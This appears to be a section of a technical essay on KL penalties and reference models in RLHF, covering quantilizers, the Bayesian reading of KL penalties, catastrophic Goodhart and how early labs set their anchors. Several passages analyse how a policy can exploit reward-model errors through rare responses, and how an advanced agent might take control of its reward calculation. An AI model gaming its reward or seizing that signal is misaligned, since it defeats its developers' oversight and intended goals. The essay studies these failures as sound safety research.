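A design by Jessica Taylor makes such an argument by limiting how much a system may optimize. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of an AI that has the task of making money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Maximizing an incomplete goal can lead to such results. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works as follows:

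1. Start with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the stated goal.
3. Choose at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

With q = 1, the system simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer.

A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The average of any harm that cannot be negative is therefore at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution, even if nobody can specify that harm in advance. Any system with this guarantee for every possible harm must have the same cap on probabilities. Among those systems, the quantilizer serves the stated goal best, because it makes the best actions as likely as the cap allows and never takes the others.

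A quantilizer has a KL of log(1/q) from its base distribution, so q = 1/400 corresponds to about 6 nats, the 2019 target for descriptive text. But a KL limit of 6 nats offers much less protection, because it restricts only the average log-probability ratio between the policy and the base. If the base takes some disastrous action one time in a billion, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 2.5 million times, while a policy with a KL of 6 nats could take it 32% of the time.

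The optimal policy for the penalized reward makes each response exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as it was under the starting model. This ratio has a cap, but the cap depends on how high the reward model's scores go and can be enormous when β is small. Choosing the best of n samples sets a firmer limit, since returning the highest-scoring of 64 responses can make no response more than 64 times as likely as before.

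A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution. If people take a disastrous action once in a million times, a system with q = 1/22,000 might take it 2.2% of the time. The risk grows over long tasks if the system quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, ten steps can make a whole sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so q has to apply to the entire plan for the guarantee to hold over a task.

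### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Tomek Korbak, Ethan Perez and Chris Buckley made the best-known argument that the reference belongs in the objective on principle. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, they interpret the optimal policy, ρ · exp(r/β)/Z, as a posterior. The reference ρ is the prior, the reward r supplies the evidence, and the goal of training is the distribution that combines them.

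They begin with a problem that remains even if the reward model is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy for each prompt gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie for the highest score. That may suit a system that chooses actions, but not a model that ought to produce a range of good texts. Better exploration cannot solve this because, as Korbak puts it in an online discussion, "the optimal policy itself is the problem".

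Suppose the reward is 1 for any text that mentions Paris and 0 otherwise, and the reference mentions Paris 1% of the time. Without a KL penalty, a policy that writes only "Paris Paris Paris" scores as well as any other that always mentions the city. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy mentions Paris 99.6% of the time, and the texts that mention it keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference. The policy is therefore almost the same as the reference restricted to texts that mention Paris.

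In the Bayesian reading, a reset makes the posterior the new prior. A team that then trains again with the same reward model counts the same evidence twice. New comparisons can justify a further update only to the extent that they add information.

The Bayesian reading does not show what the early designers intended. Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula to check how close their training came to the optimum, and did not describe it as a posterior. Korbak also applies the reading very broadly, treating early stopping and PPO's limits on each update as implicit KL penalties, and therefore as ways of updating a prior. Anthropic's nearly unpenalized training would then count as well, so we cannot use the reading to tell a team that valued closeness to human writing from one that only stopped early.

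In the discussion, one commenter objected that developers should specify what they really want and optimize that, and said that staying near the original distribution felt "like more of a hack". Korbak replied that web text may already roughly match human preferences and need only a small adjustment, in which case a reward model may only have to work on text that resembles web text. He also suggested that a good Bayesian should not trust the reward model blindly anyway. These suggestions contrast with the InstructGPT paper, which treats the difference between predicting web text and helping a user as the problem to solve.

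Another commenter asked about models that search the web, call other software or talk with a person. Their results depend partly on the environment, so producing the right distribution of text is only part of the task. Korbak agreed that this separates a policy from a model of text. He wrote that staying near the original distribution may have only instrumental value if developers want a system that makes decisions, but that closeness to human text may be valuable in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and common sense.

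The two can differ when an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 unit of reward and a gamble with a 1% chance of yielding 10 units and otherwise nothing. In this example, the reference chooses each option half the time, and β is 1.

| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the reference | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under the best penalized policy | 71% | 29% |
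| Probability after Bayesian updating on whole outcomes | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The best penalized policy weights each option by its average reward. Updating on whole outcomes instead weights every outcome by exp(r), so the rare win gets a weight of about 22,000, and the agent gambles as if it could control whether it wins. Korbak describes this optimism bias in a separate discussion of a related method. When an assistant writes one response to one prompt, the environment adds no randomness, so the two calculations give the same result.

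### Limits of the anchor as a safeguard

A reference model that imitates people also imitates their faults, as OpenAI's sign error had already shown when it produced fluent but explicit text. A team can respond by choosing better people to imitate, filtering the data or relying on the reward to correct the rest. InstructGPT's results show that these remedies only partly work. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. Both anchors were in place during training, but Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness to the user, and human writing includes plenty of toxic text for a model to imitate.

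A policy with a small KL can also behave very differently from the reference on rare occasions. Suppose a policy copies the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one strange response that has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference. Its KL is only 0.09 nats. If the reward model mistakenly scores that response at 10,000, the average reward rises by 10 units. Someone tracking only average reward and KL would see a large improvement with almost no drift from the reference.

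This problem, sometimes called catastrophic Goodhart, has no limit if the reward model's errors grow faster than the logarithm of a response's rarity. The policy can then choose ever rarer responses, produce them less often, and gain more reward at the same small KL. Capping the scores limits the gain, but a milder version of the problem remains, as the earlier gibberish example showed.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a more fundamental limitation. It examines whether a KL limit that holds a reinforcement learning agent near a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person can stop the agent from reaching nearly the maximum reward. An advanced agent might reach that reward in ways nobody wants, for instance by taking control of how it is calculated. The paper finds that the KL limit would have to be fairly tight, and that it could be loosened only extremely slowly as the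 imitator's training data grew.

This happens because the imitator is uncertain. In a situation unlike any in its data, it gives some probability to many actions that the trusted person would never take. The agent can then raise the probability of the ones that earn reward.

Comparing two hypotheses about the person shows why more data helps so little. Under the first, the person always behaves in the trusted way. Under the second, the person behaves identically until some event that has never occurred, then does whatever maximizes the reward. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, a prior that favors simple hypotheses makes it about a million times less likely. Both predict the existing data equally well, so no amount of that data changes the ratio.

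After the event, an agent can switch to maximizing reward at a total KL of at most about 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats, however long the task is. After a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator assigns the second hypothesis a much higher probability and predicts more such actions. More data helps mainly by covering more events, so that the second hypothesis has to specify a rarer one. If specifying a moment after the first N examples takes about log₂ N bits, doubling the data adds one bit, or 0.7 nats.

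The 2019 targets of 6 and 10 nats would be below this illustrative threshold, and the KL of nearly 100 nats that some of Anthropic's runs may have reached would be far above it. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because those limits applied to single responses from models that could do little except write text, and no real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. A team can also remove that particular uncertainty by collecting demonstrations in the unfamiliar situation, although others will remain.

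The result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defense of imitation. A pure imitator takes a one-in-a-million action about once in a million tries, and the danger comes from adding an optimizer that can make that action common.

### What a commitment to imitation would predict

If the early designers had believed that assistants should stay close to imitating people, they would probably have trained the reference on human demonstrations, kept the policy within a tight KL limit, and never moved the reference toward the policy. The table compares these predictions with what the teams did.

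| | Reference trained on human demonstrations | Tight KL limit | Reference never reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Partly: books, but no examples of the task | Yes: 6 or 10 nats | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | No: GPT-2 continuing "TL;DR:" | No: constant β | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Yes: summaries by Reddit users | No: constant β | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Yes: contractors' answers | No: constant β | Yes |
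| Bai and colleagues | Hardly: 14 invented conversations | No: penalty close to zero | Yes |
| *Llama 2* | Not identified | No: constant β | Not identified |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | No: a model without supervised fine-tuning | No: very small β | No: reset every 400 steps |

No pipeline clearly meets all three predictions. The style tasks come closest, but the paper gives a more specific reason for their tight limit. The labelers judged only style, so something else had to keep the text coherent.

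The two projects that used human demonstrations let the reward determine how far the policy moved. Better starting performance is reason enough to fine-tune on demonstrations first. In their tests of the KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues also tried GPT-3 as the reference. They reported similar benchmark results and did not suggest that anything important was lost.

The early teams all kept the reference fixed, but this is weak evidence of what they thought the anchor was for. A fixed reference is the natural choice for a single training run, and it makes policies easier to compare. Anthropic's project is the most informative case because it ran for several rounds, so the team could have reset the reference. But Anthropic's penalty was so weak that the context-distilled model mattered mainly as a starting point, and Bai and colleagues do not explain why they returned to it each time.

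The choices fit better with the view that the KL penalty compensates for an unreliable reward. On that view, teams would try to improve their comparisons, weaken the penalty when the reward model is harder to exploit, and drop it when the reward can be trusted. Ziegler and colleagues responded to their labelers' mistakes with plans for better data. Anthropic combined much larger reward models with a much smaller coefficient, although its paper does not connect the two. Lambert reports that reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards often dropped the penalty to help them learn.

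InstructGPT's pretraining gradients need a different explanation, because they pulled the policy toward human text in general and had nothing to do with errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to recover GPT-3's abilities, but the gradients also brought back its unwanted habits. They proposed filtering the pretraining text to remove some of those habits, which they would have had no reason to do if they had valued closeness to that text for its own sake.
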